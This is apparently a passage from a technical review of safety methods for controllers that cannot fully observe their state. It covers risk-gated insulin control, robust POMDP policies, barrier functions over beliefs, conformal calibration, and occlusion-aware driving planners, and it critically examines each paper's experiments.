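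### Estimating the risk of each action

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, published in May 2026, replaces the belief with a narrower estimate. For each action that the controller could take now, a network predicts how likely or severe a safety violation would be in the near future. Its input is a summary of the last few observations and actions. The controller then chooses in three steps:

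1. It discards every action whose predicted risk ρ is above a threshold, set to 0.25 in the main glucose experiments.
2. It scores the remaining actions with five critics, which have each learned a separate estimate of future reward. If Q⁺ is the highest estimate for an action and Q⁻ the lowest, the score is (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.
3. It takes the action with the best score. If the first step has discarded everything, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

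For example, if the estimates for an action range from 4 to 10 and its risk is 0.2, its score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The paper describes this formula, the "gate", as making the controller more conservative as risk rises. But a threshold of 0.25 removes riskier actions, so the highest estimate always gets at least 75% of the weight in the remaining scores. Most of the caution must therefore come from the threshold and from a penalty for predicted risk during training.

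The short memory is a bigger concern for hidden hazards. The theory behind the method assumes that old observations lose their relevance exponentially fast. This is plausible for many bodily processes, but a vehicle that saw a child walk behind a van would need to remember the child for as long as the child stayed there.

#### Controlling blood glucose

The first tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller received a glucose reading and chose a dose of insulin. It could not observe when the virtual patient ate, or how much of the earlier insulin had yet to take effect. It learned on each patient for a month, and the researchers measured its performance over the next 14 days. They report results for ten virtual patients, including adults and adolescents.

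They compared it with a standard PID feedback controller, a calculator that gives insulin for meals, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, two learned controllers with safety measures (Safe-PPO and Safe-DQN), and a planner that tracks a belief. The table gives the average share of time glucose was in the target range and the share when it was below 70 mg/dL, which is dangerous in the short term. Glucose was too high the rest of the time.

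| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: too low | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| Meal calculator | 58.4% | 26.3% | 54.8% | 21.3% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| Safe-DQN | 75.7% | 1.9% | 65.6% | 15.1% |
| Belief planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |

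Risk gating kept glucose in range for longest in both groups and took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the belief planner. But adults had low glucose 4.2% of the time under risk gating, or about 14 hours over 14 days, compared with 7 hours under PPO, which had no special safety mechanism, and 6 under the two safety-adapted controllers. If low glucose is the hazard that matters most, risk gating did worse than these three controllers on adults. Its 1.6-point advantage over PID in time in range is small compared with the variation between patients, whose standard deviation was 12 points under risk gating and 19 under PID.

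It is hard to tell how much the risk estimates contributed, because the controller also had fixed rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, and a hand-written teacher guided its early training. The researchers varied the length of the memory, the threshold, the number of critics and the risk penalty, but reported no test without the fixed rules.

Their check of the risk estimates has a similar weakness. Predicted risk correlated at 0.998 with the risk they calculated afterwards from the actual next glucose response, and the two fell on the same side of the threshold in 98% of steps. But they used the same formula for both and looked only one step ahead. Insulin acts over hours, so a good prediction for the next three minutes doesn't establish that a dose is safe. Predicted risk was also above 0.25 in almost half the steps, far more often than the virtual patients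 had low glucose on average, so the threshold probably doesn't correspond to a 25% chance of harm.

#### Avoiding hazards in Safety Gym

The second set of tests used two Safety Gym tasks, one in which a robot must reach a series of goals and one in which it must move in a circle. The researchers compared risk gating with PPO, eight algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning and a belief planner. CPO and PCPO, two of the constrained algorithms, had the lowest costs.

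| Method | Goal: reward | Goal: cost | Circle: reward | Circle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.4 | 110 | 25.2 | 278 |
| CPO | −0.1 | 26 | 4.2 | 61 |
| PCPO | −0.7 | 6 | 3.1 | 52 |
| Belief planner | −0.7 | 102 | 9.5 | 237 |
| Risk gating | 5.4 | 37 | 10.9 | 106 |

On the goal task, risk gating earned about half as much reward as PPO and incurred a third of the safety cost. This gave it the best ratio of reward to cost, which the paper treats as a sign of a good balance. But its cost was about one and a half times the standard budget of 25 on the first task and more than four times the budget on the second. The ratio is a poor test of safety, since an agent can improve it by earning more reward while causing the same harm. PPO ranked second by this measure on both tasks, although it ignores safety costs.

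Only PCPO kept within the budget on the goal task, but it made no progress towards the goals. No method met the budget on the circle task. The comparison needs checking, because two of the constrained algorithms, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, have identical averages and standard deviations in every column. These tests support the claim that an estimate of near-term risk that takes little compute can reduce harm compared with ignoring that risk, but they do not show that it can keep harm below a stated limit.

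### When the probabilities are wrong

All these methods rely on probabilities that nobody knows exactly, but some decisions stay the same over a wide range of values. If p is the chance of a child behind the van, the expected loss is 1,000p for driving on, 10 for creeping, and 1.5 + 207.5p for looking once before choosing. Looking has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.19% and 4.1%. The plan would therefore be the same if the true probability were a tenth of the 2% estimate or twice it.

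Outside that range the plan does change, and a designer may want a policy that performs acceptably under several different models. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define a hidden-model POMDP as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions or rewards. One of them is the true model, and it stays the same throughout, but the agent doesn't know which it is. The goal is to find the policy π whose value J is highest in its worst model:

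maximise over π: minimum over i of J(π, Mᵢ)

Their algorithm searches for the model in which the current policy does worst, improves the policy on that model for ten steps, and then searches again. The policy has a fixed number of memory nodes and chooses its next action and node based on its current node and observation. A verification program finds the worst model by grouping models in which an action has the same effect, so it doesn't have to check each one separately.

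In a small example, a robot must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions. The robot can't observe its own position, but it can detect whether there is an obstacle in its row, and a wind sometimes blows it south. If it follows a policy designed for one obstacle position, it hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. The new algorithm's policy uses only two memory nodes to identify the obstacle's position, and the robot then has at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three positions.

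The researchers also tested the algorithm on six larger problems. On the largest, with about 131,000 models, the best older method's worst-case performance was 36% below the new algorithm's. The advantage was less consistent on problems with fewer models. On one with 1,600, an older method did 10% better than the new algorithm. The new algorithm also did 23% better on that problem when it trained on ten sampled models instead of all of them, perhaps because it spent less of its one-hour limit searching for the worst model. Galesloot's Robohub article *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) notes that all the tests were simulations with discrete states and that real machines would need methods for continuous ones.

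Preparing for the worst model can make a policy more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the vehicle has time for at most one look, and the chance of a child could be 0.2%, 2% or 10%. The policy with the best worst case then creeps past every van at a cost of 10, because looking and then choosing would cost 22 if the chance were 10%. It incurs the cost of creeping even if 10% is very unlikely to be right. The guarantee also covers only models in the set, and it concerns average reward, so, like an average cost, it doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

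### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

Kraske and colleagues take a finished policy and look for the largest error δ in the sensor model that keeps the policy's loss of value within a chosen limit, even if every observation probability is off by up to δ in the most harmful direction. Here δ measures sensor error, unlike the risk limit in a chance constraint. A larger δ allows every error that a smaller one does, so the worst-case loss never shrinks as δ grows. The algorithm can therefore find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving the search range.

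For the van, suppose the designer would accept an expected cost of up to 10, the cost of creeping past without looking. The worst errors in the assumed radar rates are a detection rate that is too high and a false alarm rate that is too low. If both are off by δ, the expected cost of looking and then choosing is 5.65 + 29.6δ, which stays within the limit up to a δ of about 0.15. At that point, the radar would detect only 65% of children and give false alarms at 20% of empty vans, and looking first would be no better than creeping past without looking.

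The tolerance for error in the probabilities varies greatly between problems. In the puzzle with the tiger and the gold, a policy can lose 5% of its value if the probabilities are off by 0.0031. In *RockSample*, where a rover tests rocks from a distance to find valuable ones, the same loss takes an error of 0.14. A designer could use such figures to decide which sensors need the most careful calibration.

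They can also help in choosing between policies. Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for inspecting factory parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for one with 90%. Each passes about one bad part in 100 on the machine it was designed for. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more additional error, so it may be the better choice if the machines are likely to wear.

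The analysis assumes that observations with zero probability in the original model remain impossible. It covers a radar that misses more children than its specification states, but not one that produces a kind of reading the designer left out of the model.

### Risks rarer than the number of runs

Simulation is the usual way to estimate how often a policy causes harm, but it provides little information about events too rare to appear in the runs performed. If a policy has no collisions in n independent runs, its true risk per run could still be as high as about 3/n, because a policy with that risk would have a 5% chance of producing no collisions. A thousand collision-free runs are therefore compatible with a risk of 0.3%. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million collision-free runs.

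More general guarantees need even more data. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which states that an observed frequency from n independent samples is, with probability at least 1 − α, within this distance of the true probability:

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the distance is about 1.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to check a threshold of 25%, but not a limit of 0.1%, which is smaller than the error. Successive glucose readings from one patient are also not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

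For small models, a designer can calculate the risk instead of sampling it. Kraske and colleagues combine the policy's memory nodes with the model's states into a single Markov chain, in which every action is already decided. The calculation includes even a one-in-a-million transition, which sampling could miss. Their largest reported chain had 1.5 million states, and finding the tolerable sensor error took about 31 minutes.

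Where the model is too large for this, simulating only the dangerous situations can save many runs. In 1,000 simulated vans, each with the usual 2% chance of hiding a child, a vehicle that drives on after silence would have about four collisions, giving an estimated risk of 0.4%, plus or minus 0.4 points. If all 1,000 vans hid a child, the simulation would measure the 20% miss rate to within about 2.5 points. Multiplying that rate by 2% gives the same 0.4% risk, but with an error of only 0.05 points. The 2% itself must come from observations of real streets, because a simulated child appears only as often as the designer chooses.

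## Keeping a moving system safe with proofs over its estimated state

A shield needs a model with a finite number of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Control engineers instead prove safety with a function that measures how far the system is from danger. The method is simplest when the system's exact state is available, and researchers have extended it to systems that have to estimate their state.

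### Barrier functions when the state is known

A barrier function h(x) is zero or positive in every safe state x and negative in every unsafe one. For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The controller must keep the rate of change of h above a limit:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The designer chooses the positive constant α. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away, but only at 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. Even if it always approaches at the limit, its distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

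A safety filter imposes this limit on a controller that ignores it. At each moment it takes the proposed input u₀ and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The solution is the proposed input if it meets the limit, and otherwise the closest input that does. For example, if a planner outputs a speed of 1.5 m/s when the robot is 1 m from the wall, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. In many machines the rate of change of h depends linearly on the input, so finding the closest input is a quadratic program, which software can solve many times a second.

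The proof requires that some available input always meets the limit. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), h is its distance to an obstacle, and α is 1 per second. The filter would let the vehicle keep its speed until it was 8.3 m away, then require it to brake at 8.3 m/s², but on a wet road it might manage only 5 m/s². A better choice for h is the distance minus the braking distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration the vehicle can achieve. This h becomes negative as soon as the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

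### Margins for an uncertain position

Suppose a robot estimates that it is 2 m from a wall, and its position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The designer allows a 0.1% chance that the true distance falls short of the estimate by more than a safety margin. A Gaussian error has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 3.09 standard deviations in a given direction, so the margin must be 3.09 × 0.5 = 1.55 m. The filter can then use the estimated distance minus the margin as h.

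| Standard deviation | Allowed risk | Margin | Room left to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.1% | 1.55 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 m | 1% | 1.16 m | 0.84 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.1% | 0.62 m | 1.38 m |

The better sensor triples the robot's room to move, which also triples the speed at which it may approach the wall. Accepting ten times the risk with the poorer sensor increases both by much less.

### Barrier functions over beliefs

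A single margin does not work well for a robot that could be in either of two corridors, because its average estimated position may be inside the wall between them. The barrier function then has to take the whole belief as its input. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019) treat the belief as the state of a moving system, in which each action selects a rule for updating the belief and each observation is an input to that rule. They then search for a barrier certificate, a function over beliefs that proves the probability of being in an unsafe state never exceeds a chosen limit λ.

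The search uses polynomials that are sums of squares, since such a polynomial is never negative. This method avoids solving the POMDP, but it checks behaviour instead of correcting it while the system runs. The two examples, scheduling advertisements and teaching a learner, did not involve robots.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, March 2026) uses barrier functions to control a robot directly. In its task, a "reach-avoid POMDP", the robot must reach a goal region and avoid an unsafe one, each with a stated probability. The robot represents its belief with a particle filter, which keeps thousands of guesses, called particles, about the true state. The particles move according to the robot's motion model, and after each measurement the filter copies those that fit the reading well and drops those that fit it badly.

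The method has three parts:

- A reference controller steers the average of the particles towards the goal.
- An information-gathering controller changes that input as little as possible while making the belief more precise. It uses a Lyapunov function W, which measures how far the belief is from being precise enough. In one version, the average value of W after the next measurement must be at most c times its present value, with c below one.
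- A safety filter changes the resulting input as little as possible to keep the particles out of the unsafe region.

Writing a suitable W by hand is very hard for a belief with thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues train a network by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for remaining uncertainty. They prove that, under certain conditions, a perfectly trained network would give a valid W, but real training is only approximate. In a toy problem with two particles, the required decrease held for 98% of the sampled beliefs that were not yet precise enough.

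For an allowed risk of δ, the safety filter ranks the N particles by how close each has come to danger. It protects the safest (N + 1)(1 − δ) of them, rounded up, and ignores the rest. With 8,000 particles and a risk of 1%, it protects 7,921 and ignores 79. A shield would have to protect every state in the belief support.

### Safe at each instant or for the whole mission

Ahmadi and colleagues limit the probability of being in an unsafe state at each moment, and earlier filters over beliefs gave the same kind of guarantee. This is much weaker than limiting the probability of any violation during the whole mission. If 100 robots each carry out a 100-second mission, and each spends a different second in a forbidden area, then 99% of the robots are safe at every moment, but none completes the mission without a violation.

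Vahs and colleagues obtain a guarantee over time by giving each particle a memory of its lowest h since the last measurement. A particle that entered the unsafe region and left again therefore still counts as unsafe. If the filter's optimisation problem always has a solution, the robot stays safe for the whole interval between two measurements with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For M intervals, the paper multiplies these probabilities:

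Pr(safe throughout) ≥ (1 − δ)ᴹ

Small risks compound over repeated measurements. To keep the total risk within 1% over 50 measurements, the risk per interval must be 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%. (The paper's formula has a misprint. It raises the total risk, instead of 1 minus that risk, to the power 1/M, where M is the number of measurements.) A filter with 8,000 particles could not ignore any of them at this risk level. A filter with fewer than about 5,000 could not give the guarantee, because each particle would represent more than 0.02% of the total probability.

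The experiments used looser settings. Two of the three simulated tasks allowed a 1% risk per interval. Over 50 measurements, or 10 seconds at five per second, this guarantees only a 61% chance of staying safe. The third task allowed 10% per interval, which guarantees only a 0.5% chance over the same period.

The calculation also assumes that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. A measurement could do so if it strongly favoured a few particles already in the unsafe region, but Vahs and colleagues did not observe this in their tests.

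### Experiments with a robot that must find out where it is

In *Lightdark*, a robot moves along a line and gets its most accurate measurements at the edge of the unsafe region. In *Antenna*, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. Vahs and colleagues ran each task 100 times from random starting points. They tested their full controller and versions with parts removed, and compared it with two existing planners that search a tree of possible futures.

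| Controller | *Lightdark*: reached goal | Stayed safe | Both | *Antenna*: reached goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three parts | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Best tree-search planner | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

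The safety filter and information gathering worked well only together. In *Antenna*, the filter alone made the robot safe but nearly useless, because its belief was too vague for it to pass the unsafe region. Information gathering alone was dangerous, especially in *Lightdark*, where the best place to measure is next to the hazard.

The comparison with the tree-search planners is less informative because those planners maximise reward under a limit on average cost, which is a somewhat different problem. Even with a perfect record over 100 runs, the true risk could still be about 3%.

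In the third task, *Bumper*, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and its bump sensor is wrong 1% of the time. The researchers allowed a 10% risk per interval because, given its initial belief, the robot would not have moved at all under a stricter limit. When they required rapid information gathering, the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs, with an average path of 7.1 m. A weaker requirement shortened the average path to 4.2 m but reduced the share of safe runs to 88%.

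The robot could also get stuck. In one *Bumper* run, it hit the right-hand wall and its belief split into separate clusters. The reference controller then steered towards the goal, the safety filter blocked the move, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues solved this case by having the robot seek as much information as possible whenever it had learned nothing for one second, but they do not prove that this always works.

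The method also ran on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform detected wall impacts with its motion sensor, and a motion-capture system supplied its velocity, with artificial noise added. With 8,000 particles, the safety filter ran 50 times a second. In one run, the platform bumped the top wall to reduce the uncertainty in its estimated state, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped the wall again before settling at the goal. The information-gathering network had been trained only in simulation. These runs show that the method is fast enough for a real machine, but the paper gives no success rate for the hardware.

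### Setting a margin from recorded errors

A designer who doesn't trust the Gaussian formula can set the margin from recorded errors. Conformal calibration chooses a threshold from held-out examples so that a stated error rate holds on new cases of the same kind. With k examples and an allowed error rate δ, the threshold is the recorded error with this rank, counting from the smallest:

⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

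Suppose a designer has 19 recorded position errors and wants a margin that a new error will exceed at most 10% of the time. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the margin is the 18th smallest recorded error, say 0.31 m. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and only two of those places are above the margin. The errors need not be Gaussian. However, a 1% limit would require at least 99 recorded errors, since the required rank would otherwise be higher than the number of recorded errors.

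In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (August 2026), Jahanshahi and Chen apply this to whole runs. Each run supplies one example, the largest distance between the estimated and true state at any sampled moment. With 500 simulated runs and an allowed error rate of 5%, they set the limit at the 476th smallest distance, 0.0742 units. The error in a new run of the same kind will stay within this limit at every sampled moment with a probability of at least 95%.

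They add an allowance for how much the error can grow between samples, and in effect enlarge every obstacle by the total. They then compute a control barrier-value function. For each estimated state, this function gives the smallest safety margin that would occur before the end of the run if the best controller faced the worst permitted disturbances. Margins at later moments are weighted more heavily. The calculation accounts for the limits of the motors, so a safe input exists wherever the function is non-negative and has a gradient. A safety filter uses the function as it would an ordinary barrier function.

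The true state is guaranteed to stay clear of the obstacles for the entire run with a probability of at least 95%. The example run lasts 5 seconds and is sampled every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 251 moments. Because each run counts as one calibration example, the risks at these moments don't have to be added or multiplied. Calibrating each moment separately and adding up the risks would have required an error rate of about 0.02% per moment and some 5,000 calibration runs. The guarantee covers only the 5 seconds, and the risk compounds if the robot keeps going.

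The method also requires a lot of computation for complicated machines because it calculates the function on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the four dimensions in the example (two for position and two for velocity) give 100 million grid points, and six dimensions would give a trillion.

The evidence so far is one simulated task in which a robot with noisy position readings and no velocity sensor moves between circular obstacles. Jahanshahi and Chen show one representative path and report that safety exceeded 95%, without giving the exact figure. Two constants in the example look too small. Under the stated noise limits, the measurement error can reach 0.141 units, but the calculation uses 0.1315. The estimation error can change by at least 0.3 units per second, but the calculation uses 0.0146. Correcting the second constant would add only about 0.006 units to the margin over 0.02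 seconds, so the robot's path would probably change little, but the proof requires both constants to be valid bounds.

### Logs from drivers who could see more

Designers often learn how a system behaves from logs of human operators. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) shows how such logs can mislead a controller that has fewer sensors than the operators had. The example below uses the paper's numbers but adds a road as the setting.

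A bend in a road is icy half the time. Human drivers can see the ice, and they slow down every time the bend is icy and half the time when it is dry. The new controller cannot detect ice. The table gives the chance of getting round the bend safely.

| Action | Dry road | Icy road | According to the log | For a controller that cannot see ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100% | 10% | 100% | 55% |
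| Slow down | 90% | 100% | 96.7% | 95% |

Keeping speed looks safer in the log because drivers did it only on dry roads. A controller that followed the log would also keep its speed on ice, and have an accident in 45% of cases. More data of the same kind would only make the designer more confident in the wrong estimate.

Jing and Nakahira describe one of several corrections from causal inference, called front-door adjustment, which needs a measured variable through which the action has all of its effect. In the road example, this could be whether the vehicle actually slowed down. Suppose a random fault, unrelated to ice, sometimes prevents the brakes from responding, so the log includes drivers who tried to slow down but kept their speed. Two-thirds of the drivers who tried to slow down were on ice, so those whose brakes failed were safe in only 40% of cases. Drivers who chose to keep their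 speed were safe in 100% of cases. Since 75% of drivers tried to slow down and 25% chose to keep their speed, the corrected estimate for a vehicle that keeps its speed is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 100% = 55%. This is the true figure, calculated without any measurement of ice.

The safety certificate uses corrected estimates of long-term safety. Let Q(x, u) be the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode if the controller takes action u in visible state x and then follows a fixed reference policy. The controller may take an action only if that action's Q is at least the average Q of the reference policy's actions in that state. Such an action always exists, because the highest Q cannot be below the average.

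If the reference policy starts with a safety probability above 1 − ε, the theorem guarantees that, for every time t, switching to that policy at t gives at least a 1 − ε chance of staying safe from t to the end. As stated, this does not cover violations before t, but the same condition also implies a guarantee for the controller over the whole episode. If a violation counts as a permanent failure with a safety probability of zero, the average safety probability never falls, and at the end it equals the share of episodes without any violation.

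Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate in a simulation of a vehicle that must obey a changing speed limit on a road with hidden slippery patches. The logged driver braked harder where the road was slippery. Over ten steps, their controller met its target of 80% safety, while a barrier-function controller that used the logged statistics did not. However, they gave their controller an unbiased Q instead of estimating it from the log, so the experiment does not test the causal correction.

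The paper's model also redraws the hidden variable at every step, based only on the visible state. This may suit patches of ice, but not a child who stays behind a bus from one step to the next. The proof therefore does not cover that case, although the paper uses a child emerging from behind a bus as a motivating example.

### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees depend on how well the designer has described the errors. The 1.55 m margin is based on a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the real value is 0.7 m, the chance of exceeding the margin is 1.4%, or 14 times the allowed risk. Rare failures also raise the risk. If the robot loses track of its position 1% of the time and its error then has a standard deviation of 3 m, the overall chance of exceeding the margin rises to 0.4%.

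Conformal calibration on real recordings can account for such errors if the recordings contain enough of them. Vahs and colleagues apply the same ranking rule to particles drawn from the designer's own model of motion and noise, so this cannot show that the model is wrong. They also assume that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, which is only approximately true for any finite number of particles. The certificate can also include uncertainty about the model. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inference to do this when the system's dynamics are unknown and part of its state is hidden.

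Calibration also requires new cases to resemble the recorded ones. If the probability of an event can differ by up to d between the two (their total variation distance), a 95% guarantee can fall to 95% − d. The value of d could be large for a robot calibrated in a bright laboratory and used in a dark warehouse, and the designer could not measure it directly beforehand. Jahanshahi and Chen's method also requires knowing the true state during the calibration runs, which limits where a designer can collect data.

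Even when the cases match, the 95% is an average over all of them. If 10% of runs take place in fog, the robot could fail in half of those and never fail in clear weather, and the overall success rate would still be 95%. A designer who records enough foggy runs can calibrate them separately. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses conformal calibration to set a limit on how uncertain a learned world model's predictions may be.

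Changing the safety margin can make the old recordings unrepresentative, because a robot with a larger margin takes different routes and may have different estimation errors. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration with the updated filter until the margin stops changing. In their example the control input has no effect on the estimation error, so the test does not show how well the method works when the input does affect the error.

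Finally, a safe action may not be available. Vahs and colleagues assume that the robot can always meet a barrier condition despite random disturbances. At the noise level of their *Antenna* and *Bumper* tasks, a robot very close to a flat wall must retreat at about 0.0016/h metres per second, where h is its distance from the wall in metres. The required speed is negligible at 10 cm, but it is 1.6 m/s at 1 mm and grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Real motors have a maximum speed, so the optimisation problem can have no solution.

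Software can detect this and return the input that violates the condition least, but Jahanshahi and Chen note that their guarantee then no longer holds. The system could switch to a fallback policy such as braking, but a vehicle already too close to stop will still hit the obstacle.

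## Planning for road users who may be out of sight

Braking is a useful fallback only if the vehicle still has room to stop when somebody appears, so it has to slow down before its sensors detect anyone. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a lorry or an SUV blocked a driverless Waymo car's view of the car or cyclist it collided with.

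Planners that address this problem treat an area they cannot see as occupied unless something rules that out. They usually work in four steps:

1. The planner finds the edge of its field of view. With a laser scanner, it can trace a straight line from the sensor to the nearest surface in each direction. Everything behind that surface is hidden.
2. It places hypothetical road users behind the edge, wherever a real one could be.
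3. It computes their reachable sets, meaning all the places they could get to by each future moment under stated limits on their motion.
4. It accepts a plan only if the vehicle could still carry out a fallback, usually braking to a stop, without touching any of those sets.

For example, suppose the hidden area behind a van begins 1.5 m from the side of the vehicle's path, and nobody moves faster than 2 m/s. The reachable set then touches the path after 0.75 s.

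### From sight distance to speed

If someone could step out at a distance d ahead and stay there, the vehicle must be able to stop within d. With a reaction time τ and a braking deceleration a, its speed v must satisfy:

τv + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The first term is the distance travelled before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for the highest speed gives v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s².

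| Distance to where someone could step out | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 12 m | 9.4 m/s (34 km/h) |
| 6 m | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 2 m | 2.7 m/s (10 km/h) |
| 0.5 m | 0.9 m/s (3 km/h) |

At 30 km/h, the delivery vehicle needs just under 10 m to stop, so it must start slowing about 10 m before the point where a child could appear. The highest speed from which it can stop in time falls as it gets closer and reaches zero at that point. A vehicle that followed only this rule would never get past the van. To pass, it must either see behind the van first or get by before a hidden person could reach its path.

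### What an empty view rules out

A planner with no memory has to assume that someone could be anywhere it cannot see at this moment. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova's planner keeps a set of possible hidden road users and updates it over time:

hidden(t + Δt) = reach(seen(t) ∪ hidden(t), Δt) \ view(t + Δt)

The planner calculates where every road user it has seen, and every one that might be hidden, could be after Δt, then removes the positions that are now in view. This is the continuous counterpart of tracking a belief support. The method also keeps track of a cyclist who was visible but has just gone behind a bus.

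Suppose a car approaching a junction sees that the first 20 m of a side road are empty, and then a bus blocks its view of everything beyond the first 5 m. A planner that does not remember the earlier view must assume that another car could be 5 m from the junction. But if no car on that road exceeds 10 m/s, a planner that remembers can infer that any other car is still at least 10 m away one second later. The earlier view stops helping after 1.5 s, because by then a car could have travelled the 15 m from the edge of the area seen earlier to the edge of the current view.

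Waiting without seeing anyone shrinks the set of possible hidden road users only if they have to keep moving. On a motorway where all traffic travels at 10 m/s or more, a hidden stretch 30 m long must be empty if nothing has come out of it for three seconds. But a child can stand still behind a van indefinitely, and Nyberg and colleagues allow hidden vehicles to be stationary. In those cases, the automated vehicle has to move and look from another angle. A planner that weighs hazards by probability could still lower its estimate of the risk while it waits, since most people who are about to cross do so fairly soon.

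### Planning for what the next look will reveal

A single plan for the worst case must be safe from start to finish whatever appears, so with 12 m of visible road ahead, it must stop the car within 12 m. But the car will see more of the road as it moves. After 0.2 s at 9.4 m/s, it will have travelled 1.9 m. If its view has moved forward by the same distance and is still empty, the car again has 12 m of clear road ahead and does not need to brake. The planner can therefore keep the car's speed for now, as long as it is ready to brake if the next observation reveals something.

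Nyberg and colleagues build this into a tree of possible futures. From the car's present state, the planner samples 128 speed profiles and checks each one twice. The profile must avoid the visible traffic, assuming that this traffic moves as predicted and that nobody emerges from hiding. At the end of the profile, the car must also be able to brake to a stop without touching the reachable set of any road user, seen or hidden. (Two formulas in the paper print these conditions backwards, but the pseudocode is correct.)

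The planner then extends the remaining profiles in the same way, through five levels covering 5 s. To keep the tree small, it sorts the profiles into 32 speed ranges after each level and keeps only the profile with the lowest penalty in each range. Finally, it selects the complete path with the lowest penalty. Jerky motion and deviation from the target speed both add to the penalty. The planner repeats this process every 0.2 s.

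If the car starts with a safe fallback and takes only steps that end with another one, it always has a fallback. If the planner finds no acceptable step, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle. Nyberg and colleagues present this safety argument as an intuition, not as a formal theorem. The argument also assumes that the reachable sets include everything that road users might do. In practice, Nyberg and colleagues limit those sets using traffic rules, so the guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey those rules.

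They tested the planner in a simulation of a car driving over the crest of a hill. The car wants to travel at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, so it needs 25.5 m to stop. Near the crest it can see only 15 m ahead, which limits its safe speed to about 11.3 m/s. The researchers ran three versions of the planner, with and without a stationary vehicle hidden beyond the crest:

- The version that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time.
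- The version with a separate safety filter drove normally for 2 s, then braked hard whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.
- The version with the full tree slowed down in advance and could stop in time without the filter having to intervene.

The tree made the drive smoother than the filter because it accounted for the future loss of visibility. The paper gives only speed and acceleration curves and does not test a planner with a single worst-case plan, so the size of any gain in travel time is unknown.

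### Other assumptions about who is hidden

#### Vehicles that stay in their lanes

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, also keep a fallback ready, but they use the risk from possible hidden traffic to limit the car's speed. They assume that hidden vehicles follow the middle of a lane at a constant speed, with all speeds between 0 and 10 m/s equally likely. The planner calculates where these vehicles could be within 4 s, converts this into a risk score, and lowers the car's maximum speed as the score rises. It then computes a faster trajectory for exploring and a more cautious one as a fallback. The two share their first 0.5 s, so the car can start moving before committing to either.

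The paper's collision constraints apply to vehicles that the planner is tracking. Hidden vehicles affect only the speed limit, so the paper does not prove that the car will avoid them.

In a simulated junction with ten other vehicles, a car using the new planner crossed in 12.5 s without a collision. Cars using two existing planners also crossed safely, in 16.4 s and 17.9 s, but slowed almost to a standstill. A car using a version of the new planner that ignored hidden vehicles crashed. Zheng, Yang and colleagues later ran the crossing ten times at each of six settings, and every run took 12.5 s, so the traffic probably varied very little between runs.

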